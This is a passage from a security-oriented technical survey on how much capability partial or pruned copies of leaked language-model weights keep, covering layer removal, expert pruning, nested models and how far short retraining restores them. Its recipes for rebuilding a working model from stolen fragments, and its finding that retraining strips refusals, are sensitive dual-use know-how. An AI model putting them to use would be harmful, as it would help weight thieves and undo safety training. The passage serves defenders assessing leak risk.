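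The margin stays below zero through the early layers, then crosses zero at a particular layer and remains positive, rather than rising gradually with depth. It crosses around layer 18 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, layer 19 of 32 in Llama-2-7B and layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. In the first 13 layers of Llama-3-8B, the output matrix gives the same option for almost every question. The choices become more varied over the next five layers, and the right answer scores highest only after that.

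Shi and colleagues removed layers one at a time, recalculating Block Influence after each removal. At first, this mostly removed layers after the crossing, with little effect on accuracy. Once it began removing layers before the crossing, the margin stayed negative through the last remaining layer, and accuracy collapsed. In a copy of Llama-3-8B with half its layers removed, the ordinary hidden vectors at the end still resembled those of layer 24 in the original, but the vector at the answer position resembled that of layer 9. The copy apparently still contained much of the information but ended before the model could use it to choose an answer.

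This would explain why Qwen models tolerate so few missing layers. Qwen3-4B has only about six layers after the crossing, a sixth of its depth, while the two Llama models have about 40% of their layers after it. Across models and tests, a later crossing was associated with an earlier collapse (a correlation of −0.96). But the data cover only three models, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between Qwen and Llama. The method also requires questions with a fixed set of options, and it isn't clear what the equivalent would be when a model writes a program or an essay.

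Other results for Qwen3-4B fit this account. *Train Overcomplete, Deploy Compact* (2026) reports the model's scores after the *ShortGPT* method removed a quarter of it, which is more than the six layers it can apparently spare. MMLU accuracy fell from 71.2% to 25.2%, the level of guessing, but the copy kept 75% of its above-chance accuracy on PIQA and 60% on HellaSwag. The 7B Llama copy had lost a similar share of its layers but kept nearly all of its MMLU score.

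*What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (Zhang, Lange and colleagues, 2026) tested pruned copies of Qwen3-4B and two newer models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, on turning requests such as "dim the bedroom light to 50" into exact commands. Every copy was trained further on this task after pruning. With 10% removed, seven of eight combinations of model and pruning method lost less than 0.6 percentage points of accuracy, but accuracy dropped sharply at deeper cuts. Qwen3.5-4B withstood deeper cuts better than Qwen3-4B, but the 9B model was not consistently better than the 4B one, so the advantage of size seen in Llama models may not extend to all models.

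Damaged copies also refused more of the commands they could have carried out. On one test set, the intact Qwen3-4B refused 7.7% of such commands, while a copy missing half its layers, chosen by angular distance, refused 56.2%. Someone testing a leaked copy could mistake these refusals for surviving safety training, when the copy may only have lost the ability to name the right device and value.

### What the first, middle and last layers contribute

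Most studies of Llama-type models find that the layers that can be removed with the least harm are in the middle and later part of the model, but not at the very end. Men and colleagues removed single layers from Llama-2-7B and Baichuan2-7B and found that the first few layers and the last one were the most important. Lu and colleagues' method also chose blocks to remove from the middle-to-late part of all three models for which they show the position.

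The pattern isn't universal. Shrestha and colleagues found that removing some early layers from a Qwen model, or some deeper layers from Llama, had little effect on written tests. At many other positions, removing even one layer noticeably hurt mathematics or code. Summaries stayed largely stable with one layer removed, but the 7B copy made by Men and colleagues could no longer write them after losing nine. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which the layers that looked redundant changed with the calibration objective. Which layers are redundant may therefore depend partly on the task.

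Neighbouring middle layers can differ a great deal. Shi and colleagues removed layers of Llama-3-8B near the point where the decision margin turns positive.

| Layers removed | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 57.0% | 47.4% | 80.6% |
| 19 | 64.7% | 71.9% | 79.9% |
| 17 and 18 | 41.4% | 37.6% | 77.1% |
| 18 and 19 | 54.5% | 51.0% | 79.5% |

Layer 17 matters far more than layer 19 for two of the tests and not at all for PIQA. Withholding layers 17 and 18 of this model would damage a copy more than withholding 18 and 19, at least until the holder retrained it.

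The last layer is an exception to the rule that deep layers matter less. Removing it raised the perplexity of Llama-2-7B on a sample of books from 7.60 to 13.37. Removing only its feed-forward part, which holds about 2% of the parameters of a 7B model, raised perplexity to 12.35, while removing only its attention part raised it to 7.65. Men and colleagues suggest that the last feed-forward part works with the output matrix to turn the vector into word scores.

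Compression studies usually keep the output matrix, so there is little direct evidence of what happens without it. A holder with all the layers but no output matrix gets a vector for each token but can't turn it into words. If the model uses one matrix for both embedding and output, the holder can use the embedding matrix. Otherwise, the holder could train a new output matrix on ordinary text with everything else frozen. For LLaMA-7B, this means fitting 131 million numbers to vectors that already contain the model's prediction. That is much easier than replacing the layers, so withholding the output matrix alone is probably weak protection.

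A copy might instead contain the first k layers and the output matrix, but none of the layers in between. The decision margins indicate that, without retraining, such a copy of the first half of Llama-3-8B would be close to useless on multiple-choice tests. The first 13 layers would give almost the same answer to every question, and even the first 17 would tend to favour wrong options.

Retraining changes this estimate considerably. Gromov and colleagues also removed the deepest layers of Llama-2-70B, except the last, without using similarity to choose them. Before retraining, accuracy fell quickly toward chance. After the same short retraining, these copies did about as well as those whose missing layers were chosen by similarity, and MMLU accuracy again held until about half the layers were gone. The early layers therefore contained the information needed to answer the questions, even though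 the output matrix could not decode it directly. A guard should not treat the first half of a model as harmless just because its output is nonsense before retraining.

Someone who has only some of a fine-tuned model's layers may also be able to fill the gaps with layers from related models. *GPTailor* (Su, Shen et al., 2025) searched for the best way to combine layers from Llama-2-13B and three versions of it fine-tuned for chat, mathematics and code. The best combinations had about a quarter fewer parameters than the original and kept about 97% of its average score with no retraining. Summarization was again a weak point, with XSum scores of 16 to 17, compared with 20 to 24 for the intact models. The goal was to compress models, not to fill gaps, but the results show that layers from models with a common ancestor can work together. If the missing layers belong to a fine-tuned version of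 a public model, the public model's layers are an obvious substitute.

### Copies with only some of the experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers have many experts in place of a single feed-forward part, and a small router chooses among them. If T(x) is the set of experts that the router picks for input x, the output is

$$y(x) = \sum_{j \in T(x)} g_j(x)\,E_j(x)$$

where E_j is an expert and g_j is the weight that the router gives it. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight for each token. This design has become the norm for large models, and the experts make up most of their weights. When Zhang and colleagues removed 70% of the experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its size fell from 35 to about 12.5 billion parameters, which implies that the experts hold roughly 90% of the total.

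If an expert is missing, the router can pick the next best one, so the copy still runs, but the substitute may do something quite different. Suppose half the experts in every layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B were missing at random and the router used all experts equally often. In a given layer, the eight experts the router would normally pick for a token would then all be present only about 0.3% of the time. Any copy that works well with half its experts must therefore have lost the less important half.

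Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, choose which half to remove by running calibration text through the full model. Their score for expert j is the average size of its weighted output. If the router picks the expert for n tokens of the text, with inputs x₁ to xₙ, the score is

$$\text{score}_j = \frac{g_j(x_1)\,\|E_j(x_1)\| + \dots + g_j(x_n)\,\|E_j(x_n)\|}{n}$$

Because the average covers only the tokens sent to the expert, a specialist that the router rarely picks can still score highly. The method, called REAP, deletes the experts with the lowest scores. The table shows results with half the experts in each layer removed and no retraining.

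| Test | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GLM-4.5-Air (107B) | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Kimi-K2 (1T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short coding tasks | 0.558 → 0.541 | 0.580 → 0.515 | 0.636 → 0.619 | 0.631 → 0.624 |
| SWE-bench (repairing real software) | – | – | 0.540 → 0.522 | 0.554 → 0.576 |
| Tool use | – | – | 0.690 → 0.674 | 0.666 → 0.564 |
| Mathematics | 0.887 → 0.857 | 0.882 → 0.857 | – | – |
| Creative writing | 0.811 → 0.718 | 0.839 → 0.754 | – | – |
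| Multiple choice | 0.721 → 0.503 | 0.747 → 0.554 | 0.750 → 0.692 | 0.780 → 0.643 |

Kimi-K2 still writes code and repairs software about as well with half of its experts removed (the small rise on SWE-bench is probably noise). No result for missing layers or low rank comes close to this. However, the model got worse at tool use, where its score on multi-turn tasks fell from 0.355 to 0.164.

When experts were removed, written work held up better than multiple choice, the reverse of what happened with missing layers. The likely reason is the calibration text. Lasby and colleagues calibrated on code for the coding and multiple-choice tests of the two smaller models, on mathematics for the mathematics tests, and on stories for the writing tests. The procedure kept the experts used for those kinds of text, so broad knowledge suffered. When they calibrated on ordinary web text instead, coding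 accuracy collapsed, in some cases to zero. Whoever makes the copy therefore determines which abilities survive by choosing the calibration text.

The choice of score matters just as much. A simpler rule deletes the experts that the router picks least often. Removing half the experts this way cut Kimi-K2's coding score to 0.056 and Qwen3-Coder's to 0.010, and neither solved any SWE-bench tasks. Kimi-K2 still solved none when only a quarter were removed. An arbitrary half of a model's experts could easily perform as badly as this or worse, whereas a leaked REAP copy would be nearly as dangerous for coding as the whole model. Defenders can compute the scores and protect most heavily the experts that score highest on the abilities of concern.

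REAP copies do less well in tests on real work. *Prune, Don't Merge* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026) compressed two models with about 30 billion parameters each, using calibration text from the web-hosting company Hostinger, and tested them on five tasks. Three had short, constrained answers, such as assigning a product to a category. The other two required writing descriptions of web domains and complete marketing emails in HTML. The figures are average scores as a share of the intact model's.

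| Model | Experts removed | Short answers | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25% | 101.5% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50% | 99.1% | 70.3% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 25% | 96.0% | 95.9% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 50% | 79.9% | 42.8% |

Nemotron's writing scores are noisy because even the intact model scored only 12.8 out of 100 on the emails. Qwen's losses are more informative. Its emails lost points mostly for breaking strict format rules, with failures such as invalid JSON, broken mobile layouts or text that never ended. In languages other than English, the copies often began a domain description with the English phrase from the prompt. The calibration text may have contributed, since at least 68% of it was English and under 9% was answers. Some of these faults look superficial, and a holder might be able to correct them with little effort, so the 70% figure could understate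 how much underlying ability the copy retains.

A copy can do a narrow job with far fewer experts, so a holder with one purpose may need a much smaller part of the model than a general test would suggest. Zhang and colleagues removed 70% of the experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and then trained the copy on smart-home commands. Its accuracy was only 0.37 points lower than that of an intact model with the same training, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Lasby and colleagues cite earlier experiments that removed up to 80% of the experts without retraining, and others that went down to a single expert while fine-tuning for one task. Smart-home commands are much easier than software repair, so these results don't imply that 30% of the experts would be enough for difficult work.

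A compressed copy may merge experts by averaging them instead of deleting some, but merging can preserve less capability. In the comparison by Rasymas and Kvedaras, deletion was significantly better in 16 of 20 cases and merging in two. With the number of experts cut by a quarter, Qwen3-30B-A3B kept 93.6% of its writing score after deletion and 62.5% after merging. Lasby and colleagues explain that the router can no longer adjust the merged experts separately for each input.

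### Models trained to work with parts missing

All the copies so far come from models trained to run whole, but developers can also train a model so that parts of it work alone. In layer dropout, which Fan, Grave and Joulin proposed for transformers in 2019, each training step skips a random set of layers. With a skip rate of 20%, a 32-layer model would skip six or seven layers per step on average, and the remaining layers would learn to work without them. Gromov and colleagues suggest that such training could make a model rely more evenly on its layers. If it did, deep layers would matter more to the full model, but losing a few layers from any position might do less harm.

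Early-exit training makes the first k layers useful without the others. The developer adds a loss at intermediate layers, which trains the model so that the output matrix can produce predictions from those layers as well as from the last one. A copy of the first half of an ordinary Llama-3-8B would score at chance on multiple-choice tests, but the first half of a model trained for early exit could be a working, if weaker, language model. The developer's training records would show whether a model was trained this way.

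Nested models go furthest. Google's Gemma 3n, released in 2025, comes in a larger version called E4B that contains a smaller one, E2B. The method behind it nests the feed-forward parts. If a feed-forward part has h internal units, the smaller model uses only the first m of them:

$$\text{FeedForward}_m(x) = W_{\text{out}}[:,1{:}m]\;\phi\left(W_{\text{in}}[1{:}m,:]\,x\right)$$

Here φ is the non-linear function, and the brackets select the first m columns of one matrix and the first m rows of the other. The developer trains both sizes together, so the shared weights have to work in both. Someone who obtains exactly those rows and columns has a complete smaller model that needs no retraining. Compression results for ordinary models would greatly underestimate what this copy can do, because removing this many parameters from an ordinary model would damage it. Whoever guards a nested model should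 instead test each built-in smaller version separately and compare its scores with those of the best downloadable model.

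## Estimating what a short retraining run restores

Few developers train their models to run with parts missing, so someone who holds a partial copy will usually have to retrain it before it is much use. A short run of about a million to a billion tokens needs only one or a few processors. It often restores the copy's ability to follow instructions and write in the right format. It restores mathematical and coding ability only in part, and no short run that researchers have tried has recovered all of the lost capability.

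### What a short run costs

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Llama-3.1-8B without eight of its 32 layers has about 6.3 billion parameters, so training it on a million tokens takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ operations. One A100 processor working at 40% of its rated speed would need about five minutes for a million tokens and three and a half days for a billion.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *P² Law*, measured how much such runs reduce a copy's loss. They removed between 15% and 35% of the layers, or of the width of the running vector, from six Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Then they trained everything that remained on half a billion or a billion tokens of web text. This formula fitted most of the results:

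$$L = L_0 + \left(\frac{1}{\rho}\right)^{\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{N_0}\right)^{\delta}\left(\frac{N_C}{N_0^{\alpha}} + \frac{D_C}{D^{\beta}} + E\right)$$

L₀ is the intact model's loss, ρ the share removed, N₀ the original number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other symbols are constants that Chen and colleagues fitted to the data, with γ negative so that the loss rises with ρ. Only the term with D shrinks during training, and it shrinks more slowly as the run goes on. If β were 0.5, for example, halving that term would take four times as many tokens, and cutting it to a quarter would take sixteen times as many.

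The remaining terms imply a gap that training never closes, but no run was longer than a billion tokens, so this is weak evidence about longer runs. The formula also transfers poorly between model sizes. When Chen and colleagues fitted it to small models and applied it to a larger one with missing layers, its predictions were less accurate than always guessing the average loss, although the slope was about right. The formula can therefore help estimate when further training stops being worthwhile, but not how good a copy of a much larger model would be. Chen and colleagues put the time to train a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens at about 1,000 hours on four A800 processors. Loss is also a poor guide to ability, as Gromov and colleagues' retrained copies showed.

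### What the training repairs

Suppose a missing layer used to add f(x) to the running vector x. The next layer now receives x instead of x + f(x), which is unlike anything it met in training. We can split the missing contribution into a part that a fixed linear rule can reproduce and a remainder:

$$f(x) = c + Mx + r(x)$$

The constant c and the matrix M describe a shift that the layer applied in the same way to all vectors. Every token of training text carries information about this shift, so the neighbouring layers can learn to supply it, or to do without it, from a small amount of text. The remainder r(x) is what the layer computed for particular inputs, such as the result of a sum or a fact about one person, and a copy can relearn it only from examples that require it.

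*What Breaks and What Comes Back* (Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues, 2026) tested a linear correction at the gap, without training, on four small models. The correction restored some of the models' ability to call functions and produce structured output. But average retention over six abilities was 13 to 28 percentage points lower than after training on a million tokens, so even a very short run does more than remove a uniform shift.

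Removing eight layers from Llama-3.1-8B deletes about 1.7 billion parameters, while a typical set of adapters for the remaining layers adds about 16 million. Adapters this small cannot store what the missing layers stored, so most of the improvement from retraining must come from making better use of the remaining layers.

A damaged model may retain much of the capability it appears to have lost. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) tests models in which half the weights have been set to zero, and which pass multiple-choice tests but fail when they have to write the answer. The paper reports that a wider search through the model's possible answers raised accuracy by 3 to 21 percentage points, depending on the language, with no training. Repeated sampling found the right answer to 31.4% of the questions that the damaged model had missed, against 19.5% of those that the intact model had missed.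 In many cases the damage had lowered the right answer's rank among the model's possible answers without removing it.

Other information has to come from outside the copy. *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation* (2025) compares the attention outputs of an intact and a damaged model on the same inputs and adds the main missing components back to the damaged one. This restores much of its performance, but a holder without the intact model can't make the comparison.

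### Written work after losing a quarter of the layers

Shrestha and colleagues removed about a quarter of the layers from each of four models and trained adapters on one 80 GB processor. They took prompts from two public instruction collections, Alpaca (about 50,000 prompts) and Dolci (about 90,000), and replaced the supplied answers with new ones written by the intact model. A Llama copy kept 63.4% on written tests, against about 90% on multiple choice.

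The table gives retention for copies that had the layers with the lowest Block Influence removed and were then trained on the Dolci prompts. The written tests include GSM8K mathematics problems, XSum summaries, and two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

| Model | Multiple choice | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSum | Average of the written tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 76% | 63% | 39% | 75% | 63% |
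| Qwen2.5-7B | 81% | 33% | 28% | 40% | 86% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 86% | 26% | 39% | 30% | 88% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 82% | 40% | 51% | 72% | 7% | 42% |

Llama's copy did best by a wide margin. The written average overstates how well the Qwen and Gemma copies did, because they stayed good at summarizing but kept only about a third of their ability in mathematics and code. Mistral's copy kept 72% of the intact model's score on MBPP+, but this means little because the intact model solved only about 13% of those problems.

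When Llama trained on the answers that came with the Dolci prompts, it kept 32% on the written tests, about half as much as when it trained on answers from its intact version. Much of that difference comes from summaries, where it kept 7% with the supplied answers and 75% with the intact model's. Without summaries, the averages are 41% and 59%. A holder who cannot query the intact model should therefore expect results closer to the lower figures.

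Smaller cuts did much less harm. With the best of three rules for choosing which layers to remove, Llama kept 86% of its score on the written tests with two of its 32 layers missing, 83% with three and 70% with six. Qwen kept 90% with two of its 28 layers missing, 80% with three, 70% with five and 52% with seven. The choice of rule mattered even for the smallest cut. A Llama copy that lost two layers from the end kept 4% of its score on summaries.

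### Whether better training closes the gap

Shrestha and colleagues then gave three of the models a task that should have been much easier. They used the intact models to generate eight answers to every GSM8K training problem, trained all of the copies' parameters on about 54,000 of these answers for two passes, and then tested the copies on GSM8K. The table compares the best score from this run with the scores after other kinds of training.

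| Retraining | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 2.1% | – |
| General instructions, adapters only | 60.1% | 29.4% or 51.9% | 18.2% |
| GSM8K problems, all parameters | 51.5% | 65.2% | 11.3% |
| General instructions, then reinforcement learning on GSM8K | – | 37.4% | 28.5% |
| Intact model | 79.3% | 89.4% | 46.1% |

(Qwen has two figures in the second row because the copies lost different layers. The 51.9% is for layers chosen by testing, as in the third row, and the 29.4% for layers chosen by Block Influence, as in the fourth.)

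None of the copies came close to its intact model. But training on GSM8K problems doesn't show the most a copy can recover, because Llama and Mistral did better after training on general instructions. Only 42.6% of Mistral's training answers were correct, which may explain some of its result, but 86% of Llama's were correct, so poor answers can't explain its result. Training on a narrow set of examples may be a poor way to repair a model. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs* when they retrained a Llama copy on MMLU's own training questions. It scored 58.9% on MMLU, while a copy trained on 15,000 general instructions scored 67.5%.

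Reinforcement learning that rewarded the copy for correct final answers raised Mistral's score from 18.2% to 28.5%. The score held until about 1,500 training steps and then dropped sharply.

More training data improved some abilities and worsened others. When the number of training answers increased about tenfold, to a million, Qwen's retention rose from 33% to 54% on GSM8K and from 28% to 41% on HumanEval+. It fell from 40% to 26% on MBPP+ and from 86% to 72% on summaries, so the average barely changed, from 46.8% to 48.0%. Shrestha and colleagues take this as evidence that the size of the run doesn't limit recovery. But the larger run was clearly better for a holder who wants only mathematics.

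They also tested a published Minitron model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that Nvidia cut to half its layers and retrained on about 94 billion tokens. After a further short run on answers to the Dolci prompts, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K and 15.3% on MBPP+, or 49% and 34% of the intact model's scores. Nvidia reports better results after extra training on mathematics, code and instructions, which the published version did not receive. The low scores show that retraining on a large amount of general text is not enough to restore mathematics and code, but not how much a better choice of text could restore.

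Long reasoning is even more fragile. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested two models that reason at length before they answer. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, Qwen3-8B scored close to zero after losing a tenth of its layers, while its MMLU score declined only gradually. Once two or three layers were removed, letting the model reason for longer no longer improved its answers much.

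Wang and colleagues retrained these copies on 1,000 or 10,000 worked solutions. Training all parameters on the larger set worked best, but the copies remained far below the intact model, and the gap widened as the limit on reasoning length rose. Before retraining, every answer from Qwen3-8B with two layers missing got stuck repeating the same words. After retraining, almost none did, but the reasoning often still went in circles, using different words each time. In one problem whose solution depends on the prime number 17, a retrained copy of the other model used 11 instead and gave a tidy but wrong answer. Someone checking only for garbled or repetitive text would miss this damage. Wang and colleagues allow that retraining on a much larger scale might restore long reasoning.

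### Arithmetic and brackets

Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers from Llama, Qwen and Mistral and read the output to see what the models had lost. Llama and Qwen still wrote fluently when the missing layer was among those that mattered most for mathematics and code, so repetitive text was not the main problem. Mistral without its layer 24 had the opposite fault. It gave a valid answer and then rambled on, which had little effect on its score.

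Many of the errors were elementary. One damaged model set up a problem about hens and eggs correctly, then multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364. The researchers tested arithmetic apart from long answers by asking the models 200 questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checking whether the most probable next token was the right digit. Removing just one layer near the middle of Llama substantially lowered its accuracy. The models made similar errors in code. Without layer 23, Qwen often failed to close its brackets properly, and a single wrong bracket stops a program from running.

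Removing a quarter of the layers cut average accuracy on the one-digit questions from 72.5% to 29% across three models, and retraining raised it only to 51.1%. The Minitron model did not recover on these questions either. Two further tests required Qwen to write out its answers to the sums and to supply the missing last bracket of a line of code.

| Test | Intact Qwen | Quarter of layers removed | After retraining |
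|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, next digit only | 96% | 37% | 74% |
| Arithmetic, written answer | 80% | 22% | 59% |
| Missing bracket | 85% | 40% | 49.5% |

There are three kinds of closing bracket, so a model that picked one at random would be right about a third of the time. Measured above that baseline, the retrained copy kept only about a third of the intact model's ability. Written scores fall even in the first row, where the answer is one digit, so small errors building up over a long answer cannot be the only cause.

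Faulty arithmetic accounts for less of the loss on GSM8K than wrong reasoning does, though Shrestha and colleagues stress the rise in calculation errors. They had a language model sort 100 wrong answers from the intact Qwen and 100 from the retrained copy. Wrong reasoning accounted for 67 of the intact model's errors and 66 of the copy's, and pure calculation errors for 14 and 23. Because the intact model gets about 11% of all questions wrong and the copy about 71%, wrong reasoning rose from roughly 7% to 47% of all questions, and pure calculation errors from 1.5% to 16%. With a calculator, the copy would still get about half the questions wrong.

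### Which abilities break and which return

Dhoka and colleagues compared the widest range of abilities, but in much smaller models, with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They removed layers with low Block Influence from four models: two of 16 layers from Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B, four of 24 from SmolLM2-1.7B and seven of 28 from Qwen2.5-1.5B. They tested six abilities: following instructions, GSM8K mathematics, MMLU knowledge, refusing unsafe requests, structured output (writing data that fits a given template) and function calling (choosing a software tool and passing it the right values).

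The researchers built the training data from each intact model's answers to six kinds of prompt, keeping only answers that showed the relevant skill, for example by giving the correct final number. They then trained adapters in every layer of the copies on one million or 4.48 million tokens, divided equally among the six kinds of prompt. Most of the work on Llama and Qwen fit on a laptop with an 8 GB graphics processor.

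The table shows retention in percent right after the cut, after one million tokens of retraining, and after 4.48 million. The two retraining figures are averages over three runs.

| Ability | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | SmolLM2-1.7B | OLMo-2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 0 → 88 → 90 | 0 → 54 → 62 | 5 → 93 → 77 | 4 → 97 → 98 |
| Mathematics | 7 → 38 → 58 | 0 → 21 → 29 | 6 → 15 → 34 | 2 → 21 → 37 |
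| Structured output | 6 → 149 → 133 | 4 → 73 → 75 | 21 → 90 → 95 | 49 → 77 → 86 |
| Following instructions | 43 → 67 → 70 | 20 → 58 → 59 | 33 → 70 → 77 | 66 → 71 → 73 |
| Knowledge | 76 → 115 → 115 | 57 → 67 → 67 | 87 → 96 → 94 | 72 → 81 → 80 |

Function calling and mathematics both collapsed in all four models, keeping at most 7%. Function calling mostly recovered within a million tokens of retraining, while mathematics recovered slowly and was still improving at 4.48 million. Much of the initial failure in function calling was in formatting, since only 6% of Llama's attempts after the cut were in a readable format, and none of Qwen's were. Someone who tests a copy straight after the cut can't tell which of the two capabilities will recover quickly.

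Figures above 100% mean that training taught the copy something the intact model did badly. The intact Llama produced valid structured output only 32% of the time, so it was easy to beat. Knowledge scores have to be corrected for guessing, and for Llama and OLMo the corrected retention is barely measurable because even the intact models scored close to chance. Qwen's is clearer: it retained 24% of its above-chance score after the cut and about 42% after a million tokens of training, and the longer run added nothing. Retraining will not restore facts lost with the missing layers unless the training text contains them.

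Abilities declined in a similar order across the four models, though the orders were less alike after correcting for guessing. The models differed in how many layers they could lose. Qwen scored about zero on function calling and mathematics with just four of its 28 layers removed. Llama kept at least 75% of every ability except mathematics with one of its 16 layers removed, but with four removed, five of the six abilities were at the level of guessing.

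These results probably overstate how much a short run restores in general, because the training data closely resembled the tests, and the mathematics prompts came from GSM8K's training set. The tests were small, so any single figure could be off by about 10 percentage points. All four models are tiny by current standards. Larger Llama models have tolerated missing layers better than small ones, so a large copy might retain much more capability before retraining.

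Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) got much less from a run of similar length in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*. They removed attention heads and feed-forward units instead of whole layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a 30% cut lowered the score for following instructions from 0.74 to 0.41, while knowledge and reasoning declined more gently. Training a Llama copy on 1.5 million tokens of general instructions then raised its average score by only one percentage point, with most of the improvement in following instructions. The gain may have been small partly because the teacher was a Gemma model, which a holder could download, instead of the intact Llama. The average also covers many tests on which the copies had less to regain. Training only on mathematics problems helped less than training on general instructions, even on the mathematics test.

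Specialized models recover well within their specialty. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) removed neurons, the internal units of the feed-forward layers, from Qwen2.5 models built for mathematics or code. They started with the neurons that were least active on the model's own task compared with ordinary question answering and conversation. Then they trained adapters on about 7,000 examples of the task. The scores are for GSM8K and HumanEval.

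| Model | Intact | 20% of neurons removed | Retrained | 35% removed | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 88.3% | 57.9% | 73.8% |
| Mathematics, 1.5B | 84.0% | 68.9% | 74.4% | 22.4% | 51.3% |
| Code, 7B | 85.4% | 65.9% | 78.1% | 43.3% | 68.3% |
| Code, 1.5B | 62.8% | 32.9% | 44.5% | 6.7% | 31.1% |

Removing 35% of the neurons shrank the 7B models by about a quarter, and after retraining they kept around 80% of their scores. The general Qwen2.5-7B kept 73% on GSM8K after losing a quarter of its layers and training on the same kind of problem, so retraining repairs the loss of neurons and the loss of layers about equally well in mathematics. Before retraining, almost every answer from the 7B mathematics model continued without stopping, often after it had already given the right result. Retraining cut the share of such endless answers to 18%.

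The choice of neurons mattered far more than their number. When Siam and colleagues removed the neurons most active on the task, the models were close to failure at 5% removed and useless at 10%. They report retraining only for copies that had lost the least relevant neurons, so nobody knows whether a short run could reverse this collapse. If it can't, withholding the 10% of feed-forward units most active on its task would protect a specialized model better than withholding an arbitrary third.

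Translation, like smart-home control, can survive the loss of most of a model's experts. *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026) removes 87.5% of the experts from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. Models pruned this heavily tend to produce malformed text or reason in endless loops. After distillation, however, this one translated reasonably well, though not as well as the intact model.

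### Which parameters to train

Someone holding a partial copy can train adapters throughout it or train a few of its layers in full. Lu and colleagues compared these options on Llama-3.1-8B after removing eight layers from the end. Each run made two passes over the Alpaca instruction dataset on two A100 GPUs. The scores are averages over eight multiple-choice tests, on which the intact model averaged 63.0% and guessing would give about 31%.

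| What they trained | Memory | Time | Average score | Chance-corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters in all layers | 45.8 GB | 2.9 hours | 52.7% | 68% |
| Adapters, with the frozen weights in 4-bit form | 14.3 GB | 4.8 hours | 51.7% | 64% |
| Output matrix only | 39.8 GB | 1.9 hours | 56.0% | 78% |
| Output matrix and last three layers | 48.0 GB | 2.2 hours | 58.1% | 84% |

Training the end of the model in full was faster and better, and the ranking was the same on two other 7B models. On small models, however, Dhoka and colleagues found that training the last three layers in full only matched adapters on Llama, with an average retention of about 82% for both, and did worse than adapters by 5 to 18 percentage points on the other three models.

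The position of the gaps may explain the disagreement. Lu and colleagues cut layers from the end, next to the part they trained. Dhoka's Llama also had a single gap near the end, with the last three remaining layers on both sides of it. The other three models each had a second gap earlier in the model, which training at the end could not reach. If this explanation is right, the best layers to train are those next to the missing ones, which fits the view that a short run mostly repairs a mismatch.

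Differences in settings may have contributed too. Lu and colleagues trained their adapters with a step size one twentieth of that used by Dhoka and colleagues and by Shrestha and colleagues, which could have limited the adapters' performance. Dhoka and colleagues kept the output matrix frozen. An assessor doesn't have to know in advance which option is better, because trial runs of 300,000 tokens were enough to identify it for all four small models.

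Which layers are missing can matter more than any of this. Lu and colleagues also removed eight random layers from Llama-3.1-8B, and after adapter training the copy scored 31.1%, the same as guessing. Two 7B models with randomly removed layers also ended at chance, though a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model kept over half of its above-chance score. Each result comes from one random draw and a fairly weak training method, so a more determined holder might do better.

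### Refusal of unsafe requests

Removing layers also weakened the effects of safety training. When Dhoka and colleagues gave their models 100 unsafe requests, the intact models refused between 66% and 97% of them, and the models with layers removed refused between 29% and 51%.

How often the retrained copy then refused requests depended on its training data. The intact Qwen refused 97% of unsafe requests but also 51% of harmless ones. When safety examples made up a sixth of the training data, the retrained copy came to refuse 59% of harmless requests after a million tokens. When the data contained no safety examples, it refused 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones. The second result is more realistic for a leak, because a holder has no reason to include safety examples.

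The researchers detected refusals by searching for set phrases, a method that agreed with a human reader on 92% of a sample. They did not check whether the answers to unsafe requests were harmful, and a badly damaged model may comply without being able to help. Ordinary retraining can weaken refusals even in an intact model, though *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that about 50 safety examples are enough to restore them. A guard should assume that a retrained copy will answer any request it can.

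### Tests for an assessor

An assessor with access to the full model can build the suspected copy and retrain it. The assessor should run the tests below on the copy before retraining, after about a million tokens of retraining, and after at least five million, since an ability that is still improving at the last stage has not finished recovering. The assessor should also run the tests on the intact model and on the best downloadable model, which should first get the same retraining as the copy.

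1. School mathematics problems with written solutions, and a set of competition problems with a generous allowance for thinking. The second set matters most if the original is a reasoning model.
2. Programming tasks, scored by running the code. Counting syntax errors separately will show whether a little more training might fix many failures at once.
3. Function calls and structured output. A score near zero before retraining says almost nothing about the score afterwards.
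4. One-digit sums and missing brackets, which take minutes to run and detect damage that fluent text can hide.
5. Knowledge questions in two forms, multiple choice with a correction for guessing and open questions with several attempts allowed. Right answers that appear only on later attempts are probably within reach of further training.
6. Summaries or other ordinary writing, with a count of answers that loop or never end. The assessor should score these answers again after cutting them off at the first complete result.
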